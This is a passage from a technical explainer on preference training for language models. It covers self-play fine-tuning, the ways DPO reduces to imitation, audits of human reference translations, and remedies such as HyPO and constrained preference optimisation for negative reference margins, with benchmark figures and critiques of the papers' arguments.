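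The best-known method that uses this shortcut is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, the current model answers prompts from its own fine-tuning dataset, and a loss like DPO's trains it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. The updated model then writes the rejected responses for the next round. The paper calls the dataset's answers human, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the experiment is also a case of distillation (training one model on a stronger model's output). The shortcut is also easy to apply to translation and summarisation, because their datasets usually pair each source text with a human-written version that researchers treat as correct.

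### How DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues analyse a version in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model generates new rejected responses throughout training. They prove that, for small β, this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The proof turns on the part of the DPO gradient that lowers the rejected response's log-probability. When the rejected response is a fresh sample from π, the average of ∇log π(y_l) is

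Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always sum to one. If every pair had the same weight, the rejected responses would cancel out on average. Only the upward push on the chosen responses would remain, and that is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The weights do vary, but only slightly while implicit rewards are close to zero. Approximating σ(z) by 1/2 + z/4, Pan and colleagues find that the gradient of the loss is roughly

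(β/2) · ∇[supervised fine-tuning loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is weak, so imitation of the reference responses dominates. No term depends on whether the model's own answers are better or worse than those responses. The approximation is most accurate early in training, because log-ratios summed over hundreds of tokens can later make implicit rewards large even when β is small.

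Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on Tülu 3 8B SFT, using the best-ranked responses as the fixed chosen ones. On UltraFeedback prompts, the model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with further supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods differed by at most 0.9 points on the other four benchmarks.

### A good model pulled back

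Suppose a model gives the good answer, A, 65% of the time and the bad answer, B, the rest of the time, while only 50% of the reference responses are A. If we pair a random reference response with a random answer from the model, the two match in half of the pairs. In 17.5%, the reference response is A and the model's answer is B, so the label is right. In the other 32.5%, the reference response is B and the model's answer is A, so the label is wrong. Therefore, 65% of the pairs that differ teach the model to prefer B.

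How far this pulls the model back depends on β and on how often the model rewrites the rejected responses. SPIN keeps them fixed within a round. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that a round's optimum is then

π_new(y) = π_old(y) · [π_data(y)/π_old(y)]^(1/β) / Z,

where π_data is the distribution of reference responses. This is the DPO optimum from the previous section, with the old model as both the reference policy and the source of rejected responses. If the model instead samples new rejected responses throughout training, they come from π itself. Putting π in place of π_l in the DPO optimum and solving for π gives

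π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)) · π_data(y)^(1/(1+β)) / Z,

a compromise between the starting model and the reference responses. The table shows how often the 65% model would give A after training to each optimum.

| β | One SPIN round | Rejected responses sampled throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 51% |

With continual sampling and β = 0.1, the model ends up almost exactly where supervised fine-tuning would put it. With fixed rejected responses, a low β makes the model overshoot and become far worse than the reference responses. At β = 0.5, a second SPIN round would take it from 35% back to 65%, and further rounds would alternate between these two values indefinitely.

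The overshoot helps when the reference responses are better than the model's own. A model that gives A 40% of the time would reach 97% after one round at β = 0.1, although only half of the reference responses are A. The next round would bring that figure back down. Real training stops far short of these optima, so the swings should be much smaller. However, Chen, Deng and colleagues recommend raising β as the model approaches the reference responses, to keep training stable.

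### Where self-play stops

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that once the distribution of a model trained with SPIN matches that of the reference responses, no change to the model can lower the expected loss. If the distributions differ, there is some β at which training can still lower the loss. They acknowledge that a fixed set of reference responses therefore "imposes a ceiling" on the model. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classifies SPIN as adversarial imitation that recovers a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

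A model can gain a lot before it reaches that level. In the original 2024 experiments, SPIN used 50,000 UltraChat prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat data. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Extra passes of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes fresh rejected responses at every step. SPIN and supervised fine-tuning have the same target, but SPIN trains directly on the differences between that target and the model's current answers.

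Later experiments found that a model's scores can also fall during SPIN training. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of SPIN on a model from the same 7B family and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. The average was 38.56 before training and 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 after successive rounds. Between the third and fifth rounds, the average fell only slightly, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 57.7 to 53.6, while instruction following improved from 14.5 to 22.9. *SPACE* (2025) also reports that SPIN first improved on its base model and then declined, as did self-play versions of two other preference losses.

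Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to a training signal that vanishes when the model's answer is identical to the reference response, because the loss on that pair is then the same for every policy. Identical answers must be rare in open-ended dialogue, though, and chance labels seem a more general cause. Once the model's answers are about as good as the reference responses, the label on each pair does not indicate which answer is better. Each pair still has only one label, so training can keep lowering the loss by fitting it.

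The proposed remedy, T-SPIN, drops the reference policy and adds a second comparison, which counts the current model's answer as better than the original model's. The average score rose in every round, to 43.47, but reached only 41.79 without the second comparison. Nobody checks the added labels either, and they are likely to be right only if earlier rounds improved the model.

Always preferring the reference can also penalise correct answers when a task has more than one. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8B Llama model to write spreadsheet formulas. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but ordinary SPIN rejects whichever one differs from the reference formula. If the reference uses SUM in one example and addition in another, the updates conflict.

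Xie's solution is to run both formulas before weighting the pair. If the model's formula gives a different result from the reference formula, it counts as a full negative example. If the results match, it gets at most a quarter of that weight, enough to encourage the conventional form. Exact copies and formulas that fail to run get zero weight. The method raised the share of formulas with the right result from 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 87.1%. But running the formulas shows only whether their results agree, so if the reference formula is wrong, a correct formula from the model still counts as a full negative example. Automatic graders with wrong answer keys have the same problem.

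### How good are human translations?

Translation offers the most direct measurements of reference quality. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) examined FLORES-200, a respected dataset of human translations. They took 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, an open 13-billion-parameter translation model, translated the same sentences.

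Most automatic metrics measure similarity to a reference translation, so they cannot rank another translation above the reference. Xu and colleagues instead used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two models of about 10 billion parameters that can score a translation from the source sentence alone. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, how often the model's translation scored higher than the human one.

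| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Human reference | 85.31 | 88.82 |
| Into English | ALMA | 88.33 (73%) | 92.68 (60%) |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 89.21 (79%) | 94.66 (54%) |
| From English | Human reference | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| From English | ALMA | 85.62 (42%) | 93.07 (35%) |
| From English | GPT-4 | 87.30 (49%) | 94.21 (38%) |

Part of the difference between directions comes from how FLORES-200 was made. Its translators worked from English into the other languages, so the English "references" are the original text. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", meaning the fifth electoral council formed under Haiti's president. The Chinese version says that Martelly was selected for the council for a fifth time, and both models translated that mistake faithfully. The pair is still bad training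 data for Chinese-to-English translation, but because the Chinese is wrong, not the models' English. Translations from English are a fairer test of the human translators, and the models beat them between 35% and 49% of the time. If the scores are right, always choosing the human version would have mislabelled a large minority of those pairs.

### Ranking the translations instead

Xu and colleagues therefore ranked the human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations of each source sentence by the average of their two scores. They used the highest-scoring translation as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one, and discarded the third. Human references made up only 17% to 27% of the resulting preference data, depending on the language.

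Their training method, contrastive preference optimisation, uses the loss

−log σ(β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l)) − log π(y_w).

The first term is DPO's loss without the reference policy, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translation. They started from ALMA and trained for one pass over about 20,000 pairs, plus 1,000 that people had labelled. The number of parameters they updated was only 0.1% of the number in the model. The next table gives average KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores, in that order, on test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

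| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 82.66 / 92.76 | 81.50 / 86.74 |
| + supervised fine-tuning on chosen translations | 82.42 / 92.54 | 81.99 / 88.40 |
| + DPO | 82.07 / 92.25 | 81.36 / 86.58 |
| + contrastive preference optimisation | 85.74 / 94.05 | 82.43 / 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 / 93.23 | 82.60 / 89.41 |
| Human reference | 83.47 / 92.85 | 80.10 / 85.77 |

The trained model outperformed both GPT-4 and the human references when translating from English, and came close to GPT-4 when translating into English. DPO on the same ranked pairs slightly lowered every average, so better labels alone did not produce this result. Adding the supervised term to DPO improved it significantly, so much of the gain seems to come from keeping the chosen translation's probability from falling. The main ablations vary the loss and the sources of the translations but not the labelling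 rule, so they don't show how much worse the model would have been if the human reference had always been chosen.

The rejected translations mattered too. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translations with words randomly deleted and swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. The model apparently learns more when the rejected translation is fluent with a small flaw than when it is obviously damaged.

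### Do the scorers simply prefer machine output?

The same metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, were used to select the training data and grade the results. If they score the style of machine translation too highly, that bias could explain both the low scores for human references and the later gains.

Xu and colleagues offer several replies. They rebuilt the pairs with each scorer alone, and the gains were similar on both. For example, training on data selected by XCOMET alone raised the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English to 85.43. The two scorers are related and could share a bias, but scores on BLEURT, a metric from another family, also improved significantly. Xu and colleagues also argue that if bias alone could raise the scores, DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same data would have raised them too. This is weaker evidence, since those methods may have failed to teach the model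 what the scorers rate highly, and supervised fine-tuning did raise the scores for translation into English.

Human ratings give better evidence that training improved the model. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6 without knowing which model had produced each one. The average rating was 4.86 for ALMA and 5.16 for the trained model. The trained model's translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and tied in the rest. However, these ratings do not test the audit, because the raters did not score the human references.

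*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses data from the WMT competition, where expert annotators, rather than a learned metric, assess the human reference by marking its errors as they do for the competing systems. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, it came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of 19. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

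These rankings support the central claim of the 2024 audit but also limit it. A reference translation ranked sixth is worse than five systems and better than the other entries. Always choosing it would be a poor rule for developers of a leading system but might still be reasonable for developers of a weak one.

Some "human" references also take much of their wording from older machine translations. *StalePO* (2026) studied 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments in which people had corrected the output of an older translation system. In 55.3% of segments, the corrected text was closer to that system's wording than to a newer model's, and in 23.7% it was closer to the newer model's. Some similarity to the older output is inevitable when people edit a draft. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by 8.4 points, while methods that produced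 better translations scored lower. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' method lowered average BLEU for translations from English from 31.9 to 27.0 even as the other scores rose.

Using a learned judge instead of assuming the reference is better introduces other errors. According to *M²PO* (2025), models that score translations without a reference have become the preferred source of reward in translation training, and their reliability limits what it can achieve. The WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that use such metrics to select their output, and that human evaluation would supersede the results.

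*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) checked a metric's rankings of 200 English-to-Spanish translation pairs against blind human scores. The annotators preferred the metric's chosen translation in 112 pairs and the rejected one in 66, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, they agreed with the metric 63% of the time.

### When the shortcut is sound

Always preferring the reference response works when it is reliably better than the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is usually true when a weak model learns from experts or from a much stronger model, which is probably why SPIN's early rounds help. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, the reference answers came from a weaker model, and an 8B Llama model got slightly worse after training to prefer the 3B model's answers to its own.

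The A/B example gives a rough idea of when to switch from always preferring the reference to using an imperfect judge. If half of the reference responses are good, the share of pairs with one good and one poor answer that the shortcut labels correctly equals the share of the model's answers that are poor. A judge that is right 63% of the time therefore does better once more than 37% of the model's answers are good. If 90% of the reference responses are good, the same judge does better only once more than about 84% of the model's answers are good. These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate on every pair, but real judges should do better when the difference in quality is large.

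A developer can estimate how the model's answers compare with the reference responses by having people judge a sample of both without knowing which is which. The developer needs to repeat this check during training, because a label that always marks the reference as better becomes less reliable as the model improves. When the model catches up, the developer can keep the reference responses in the dataset and have a judge decide which answer in each pair is better, as in the mixed datasets that Pan and colleagues built.

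## What happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response?

DPO's loss depends on how far each pair's margin has moved from the reference policy's margin. If the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, the reference margin is negative, and the loss can fall a long way while the model still favours the rejected response. Two papers from 2026 call this a flaw in DPO and propose closely related repairs. One also argues that DPO and RLHF have different objectives when the reference margin is too low, but the argument fails because whether the two methods agree depends on the number of labels per pair. The practical problem is real, but its size depends heavily on β.

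### A weight that falls too early

In a DPO step, each pair has the weight

σ(−β × (trained margin − reference margin)).

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that this weight can become small while the model still ranks the pair wrongly, an effect they call "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the reference policy gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one. Training has raised the model's margin to −1, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. Because the margin has risen by 2, the pair's weight is σ(−2), or 0.119.

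With β at 0.1, a more common setting, the same margins give a weight of σ(−0.2), or about 0.45, so the pair has lost only a tenth of its initial weight. Real margins can be much larger than 3, though. Yang and colleagues measured reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 46.69. If a pair starts with a margin of −47 and β is 0.1, its weight is only 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With β at 0.01, the weight at that point is still 0.38.

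Yang and colleagues also write that the gradient is small when the reference margin is far below zero. This is wrong at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. Later, a pair whose margin has gone from −3 to −1 has the same weight as one whose margin has gone from 3 to 5, although the policy still favours the rejected response only in the first pair.

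Chen and colleagues express the same difficulty in terms of the loss. If the reference margin is −c, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, it must fall to 0.55 for a pair with a reference margin of −3, but to 0.009 for a pair with a margin of −47.

In 2024, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for five passes over Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen mainly because the margins of correctly ranked pairs had grown.

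Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, two public models trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs in the AlpacaFarm validation set correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated that both would have ranked 99% correctly at the DPO optimum, taking the median estimate over a range of β values. The location of the optimum can therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall, and most of it must come from how training proceeds and when it stops.

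It is also unclear how much these rankings matter, because a model can learn to rank two given texts without learning to write better ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in Pythia's training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's answers rose together, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Do DPO and RLHF part ways?

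Yang and colleagues start from the formula for the RLHF optimum, in which the optimal margin is the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by β. This sum is positive only if

reference margin > −(reward difference)/β.

They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies this condition. They argue that when a pair violates it, RLHF produces a policy that favours the rejected response, while DPO optimises only for an advantage over the reference policy. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still favour the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference policy does, and say DPO can get stuck there.

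In the A/B example, the reference policy gives the good response, A, a probability of 20%, so the reference margin is −1.39. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the condition requires a reference margin above −1, so this pair violates it. The undesirable solution space contains every policy that gives A a probability between 20% and 50%, including RLHF's optimum of 40%.

Whether DPO agrees with RLHF here depends on the labels. With a thousand raters, both methods have the same optimum of 40%, even though the pair violates the condition. Chen and colleagues' rule for this case places no condition on the reference margin.

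With a single label for A, DPO pushes A's probability towards 100%, while RLHF with the true rewards still stops at 40%. The low reference margin does not cause this difference. If the reference policy gave A 80% instead, which comfortably satisfies the condition, RLHF's optimum would be about 92%, and DPO with one label would still push A's probability towards 100%.

Yang and colleagues miss this because the two halves of their proof use different assumptions about labels. To show that the condition is sufficient, they assume that labels appear in the proportions given by the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the RLHF optimum also the DPO optimum. To show that it is necessary, they give the pair one fixed label and point out that a margin slightly above RLHF's optimum has a lower loss. In the example, raising the margin by 1 beyond that optimum lowers the one-label loss from 0.31 to 0.13,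 and it would also lower the loss if the reference margin were positive. With labels in Bradley–Terry proportions, the same change raises the average loss from 0.58 to 0.66.

The paper's main text calls the assumption of a positive optimal margin "essential" to DPO's derivation, but an appendix partly withdraws this. It says that the algebra holds whatever the margin's sign, and that only the equivalence of the DPO and RLHF objectives needs the assumption. This is because DPO's loss always falls as the margin rises, so DPO's optimal margin is infinite, while RLHF's may be negative. That describes datasets with one label per pair, where the two optima differ even if RLHF's is positive. An infinite margin also favours the chosen response, so DPO's optimum on such data lies outside the undesirable solution space. DPO can then leave a model inside that space only if training stops too soon.

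Yang and colleagues concede in another appendix that RLHF also favours the rejected response when the condition fails. They regard this as a correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, and say that developers can diagnose it and then adjust β or improve the reward model. They argue that DPO's failure is invisible because the loss curve looks healthy. They are right that a falling loss does not show that the model favours the chosen responses. But developers who use DPO can also change β, and can track the trained margin alongside the loss.

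### How common are negative reference margins?

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. They take this as evidence that the problem is common even for a model that is already instruction-tuned.

The share of pairs that violate the condition is almost the same as the share with a negative reference margin, because adding the reward difference divided by β rarely changes the margin's sign. That term averaged only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69. When Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the model, 53.2% of pairs had negative reference margins and 52.9% violated the condition.

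An average correction of 0.20 also seems far too small. At β = 0.1 it implies an average reward difference of 0.02, and raters would split 50.5% to 49.5% between two responses with that difference. Such labels would provide little information for preference training. The reward scores more likely use a different scale from the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, where a difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-reward response.

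The violation rate falls considerably under more plausible rewards. The table is based on the assumptions that the reference margins are normally distributed, matching the reported spread and the 45.5% figure, and that every pair has the same reward difference.

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | β | Correction | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 45.5% |
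| 73% | 0.1 | 10 | about 37% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 30 | about 23% |
| 73% | 0.01 | 100 | about 1% |

Negative reference margins are common. Yuan and colleagues computed margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned model and a model with further preference training. The stronger versions had fewer negative margins, but about 45% of pairs were still negative for the model with further preference training. Chen and colleagues had found in 2024 that reference policies rank the responses in most preference datasets poorly, and that fine-tuning the policies on the chosen responses barely helps. Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model which of two responses is better.

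However, a margin can be negative because the chosen response is longer, even if the reference policy doesn't favour worse answers. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one lowers the margin by 50, which is more than one standard deviation in the Llama data. Chosen responses tend to be longer. When Chen and colleagues divided log-probabilities by length, the ranking accuracy of four preference-trained models rose from 40–42% to 53–54%. They caution that this correction may not be meaningful, because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

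The model is also extremely unlikely to produce either response in a pair word for word, so which one is more probable is weak evidence about the kind of answer it usually gives. In the A/B example, a negative margin means that most of the model's answers are bad, but only because the example has two possible answers.

### Clipping the reference margin

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose is Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. It leaves positive reference margins alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

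HyPO loss = −log σ(β × (trained margin − max(0, reference margin))).

In their example, where the margin has risen from −3 to −1 at β = 1, HyPO gives the pair a weight of σ(1), or 0.73, instead of DPO's 0.119. HyPO keeps the weight on a wrongly ranked pair above one half until the two responses are equally likely. For a pair whose margin starts at −47 with β at 0.1, HyPO's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.5 as the margin rises to zero, while DPO's falls from 0.5 to 0.009.

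Clipping also moves the optimum. With a thousand raters and β = 1, HyPO's loss in the A/B example is lowest when the model gives A about 67%, compared with 40% for DPO and RLHF. This is still below the raters' 73% because HyPO changes only the copies of the pair in which A is chosen. When B is chosen, the reference margin is positive, so HyPO leaves it unclipped and it still pulls the model towards B. HyPO gets closer to the raters' preference by relaxing the KL penalty on some pairs, which would not be an improvement if the reference policy were reliable on those pairs.

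In the best-controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with each loss, keeping every other setting identical. They also tested DPO combined with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. "Correct ranking" in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

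| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO + supervised fine-tuning | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |

HyPO's answers also beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. These runs used β = 0.01, where premature satisfaction is mild. As a pair's margin rose from −47 to zero, its weight would fall from 0.62 to 0.5 under HyPO and from 0.5 to 0.38 under DPO. If the margins were similar to those in Yang and colleagues' data, a fairly modest shift of weight towards misranked pairs produced a gain of 4.5 points.

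The headline result is much larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. This is the mean of 12 relative gains, from four models that each have two scores on AlpacaEval 2 and one on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries. The gains range from 10.8% to 75.9%, and the largest comes from a score that rose from 7.9 to 13.9. The average gain is 8.9 percentage points.

That version of HyPO differs from DPO in two other ways. Its reference policy is a model of the same architecture that has already had preference training, and its loss raises the required margin for every pair by 10. Yuan and colleagues removed these additions in an ablation on the two Llama models. Averaged over the AlpacaEval scores, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points and clipping alone by 4.7. Clipping, the mechanism the paper is about, therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

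The full HyPO method also improved on DPO for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model (from 50.4 to 55.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval) and for Qwen 2.5 7B (from 27.9 to 38.0). Yuan and colleagues say it maintains or improves performance on every other task they tested, but it scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with 49.7 against 54.7 on the Llama base model and 70.3 against 73.5 on the instruction-trained one. Its averages over six benchmarks of these other tasks were close to DPO's.

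### Adding a margin to every pair

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation, starts from the RLHF objective and adds γ times the average trained margin of the preference pairs. The extra term rewards the policy directly for favouring chosen responses. Deriving a DPO-style loss from this objective gives

−log σ(β × (trained margin − reference margin) − added margin),

where

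added margin = γ × [1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)].

The reciprocals appear because the derivative of log π(y) is 1/π(y). Strictly, they should use the optimal policy's probabilities, but Yang and colleagues substitute the reference policy's so that the added margin stays fixed during training. Pairs to which the reference policy assigns low probability get a larger added margin, which keeps their weight high for longer.

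According to the theorem, a large enough γ makes the optimal policy favour every chosen response. In the A/B example with β = 1, the added margin is 6.25γ, and γ = 0.062 should be enough. But the proof uses a formula for the optimum that does not minimise the loss when the same pair is labelled both ways, because the copies with B chosen receive the same added margin. With a thousand raters and γ = 0.062, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 46%. Raising γ to 0.25 moves the optimum to 68%, so the method does shift the policy in the intended direction. The guarantee holds when each pair has only one label, but ordinary DPO's optimum also favours every chosen response in that case.

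The formula is harder to apply to real text because the probabilities of whole responses are so small. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e^−200, and the reciprocal is about 10^87. An added margin of that size would keep the pair's weight at 1 no matter how strongly the model came to favour the chosen response. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues presumably rescaled these probabilities or used the simpler version they also describe, in which every pair has the same added margin.

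On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, constrained preference optimisation scored 26.6 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for DPO. The difference was larger on Arena-Hard, at 32.6 to 28.9, where the 90% confidence intervals barely avoid overlapping. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, strict accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 34.0% for DPO.

### Starting from a degraded model

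To test their theory, Yang and colleagues made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses in 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data. They then used the degraded model as both the starting point and the reference policy for training on the remaining pairs. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Data used to degrade the model | Negative reference margins | DPO | Constrained preference optimisation |
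|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

Both methods start from the same degraded model and train on the same pairs, so the 8 to 12 point advantage over DPO comes from a fair comparison. Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of training pairs in the undesirable solution space. It rose from zero as margins began to improve, then fell quickly with constrained preference optimisation, while DPO left many pairs just short of a positive margin. Premature satisfaction would produce this pattern.

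The experiment gives much weaker support for the claim that a bad reference policy harms DPO. The model in training starts in the same degraded state as the reference policy, so its low scores may come from the bad starting point instead. As degradation grows, the amount of preference data also shrinks, from 80% of the original to 60%. DPO's scores do not fall steadily either, since the 40% model did slightly better than the 30% one. There is no DPO score for the undegraded model from the same judge, but constrained preference optimisation scored 34.0 on that model with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so degradation clearly hurt that method too.

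Telling the two explanations apart would take two more runs. One would start from the good model and use the degraded model only as the reference policy. The other would start from the degraded model and use the good one as the reference policy. If the reference policy is the cause, DPO should do badly in the first run and recover in the second.

### Two verdicts on the same repair

The two remedies are closely related, although they are derived differently. Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter variant, which requires every pair's margin to reach a threshold γ. Combining the terms of its loss replaces the reference margin with max(reference margin, γ), which is HyPO's formula with a threshold of γ instead of zero. The smoothed versions in the two papers are also identical.

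Yang and colleagues did not test this variant, but they compared their main method with a "clipped-reference baseline" that is the same as basic HyPO, and the baseline did badly. The table shows the main scores from both papers, all of which are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Source | Method | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | DPO | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 40.9 |
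| Yuan and colleagues | HyPO, full version | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 49.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 25.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Constrained preference optimisation | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 26.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Constrained preference optimisation | GPT-4.1 | 34.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Clipped reference margin | GPT-4.1 | 23.9 |

The last row is not directly comparable with DPO's 25.1, because the two scores come from different judges. Yang and colleagues had to change judges partway through because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, and constrained preference optimisation scores 7.4 points higher under the new one, GPT-4.1. Without a DPO score from GPT-4.1, their results show that clipping did worse than the added margin, but not whether it improved on DPO.

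The DPO baselines differ even more than the judges. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, trained the same starting model with DPO on another version of UltraFeedback and obtained 41.8, close to Yuan and colleagues' 40.9 and far above Yang and colleagues' 25.1. The gap of about 16 points is larger than either remedy's improvement over its own DPO baseline with this starting model. A gain over a weak baseline may partly reflect better settings, so the 41.2% average cannot be compared directly with the poor result for clipping. A fair comparison would need one dataset, one judge and equal tuning of β for all three losses.

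### Gains from the opposite treatment

If premature satisfaction were the main obstacle, giving misranked pairs more attention should help, and giving them less should hurt. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly good. It includes HyPO and a method by Sun, which adds a penalty to DPO only while the model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The penalty lowers the probability of the answer the reference policy produces when it picks the most likely token at each step. Sun's method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 41.8 to 46.4, and Gemma 2 9B's from 66.9 to 78.2.

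Sun varies the form and strength of the penalty but always applies it only to misranked pairs, so the experiments do not show whether this restriction helps. The penalty also treats the reference policy's own answer as bad whenever the model misranks the pair. Sun acknowledges that some of these answers may be acceptable and leaves identifying them to future work.

The second prediction fails. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, but they draw the opposite lesson and give those pairs less weight. Their loss concentrates on the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. They report that it beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. When Yuan and colleagues tested FocalPO as a baseline, it beat DPO on 11 of 12 scores. On the Llama base model, its length-corrected score was 27.2, not far below the 28.8 of HyPO with clipping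 alone.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also favours leaving out hard pairs. It ranks pairs by validation loss, a measure of difficulty that need not match the reference margin, and trains on an easier half of the data. These models outperformed all the baselines on three benchmarks. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, which suggests that some pairs are too difficult for a small model to learn.

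These results may be compatible because misranked pairs differ in kind. Some show a real weakness in the reference policy, which extra weight helps the model to correct. In others, the chosen response is merely longer, or the two responses are so close that the label is nearly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs DPO has most trouble learning are substantially longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones tend to have less ambiguous labels. If misranked pairs are mixed in this way, giving them all more weight or all less weight could improve on DPO, for different reasons. Alternatively, both changes may work by altering the overall strength of training, and the choice of pairs may matter less. Giving extra weight to randomly chosen pairs would test this.

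Some misranked pairs have the wrong label. If the reference policy gives the good response 80% probability and the bad one 20%, and a rater mistakenly chooses the bad one, the reference margin is −1.39. A poor reference policy can produce the same margin when the label is correct. DPO gives the mislabelled pair an initial weight of 0.5. At β = 1, HyPO gives it 0.8 and so trains the policy more strongly towards the bad response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in this way when many labels are wrong. A developer cannot distinguish the two cases from the margin alone, but a blind check of some pairs with strongly negative reference margins would help them judge whether to trust the labels or the reference policy.

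## Should the reference policy be weakened, replaced, updated or dropped?

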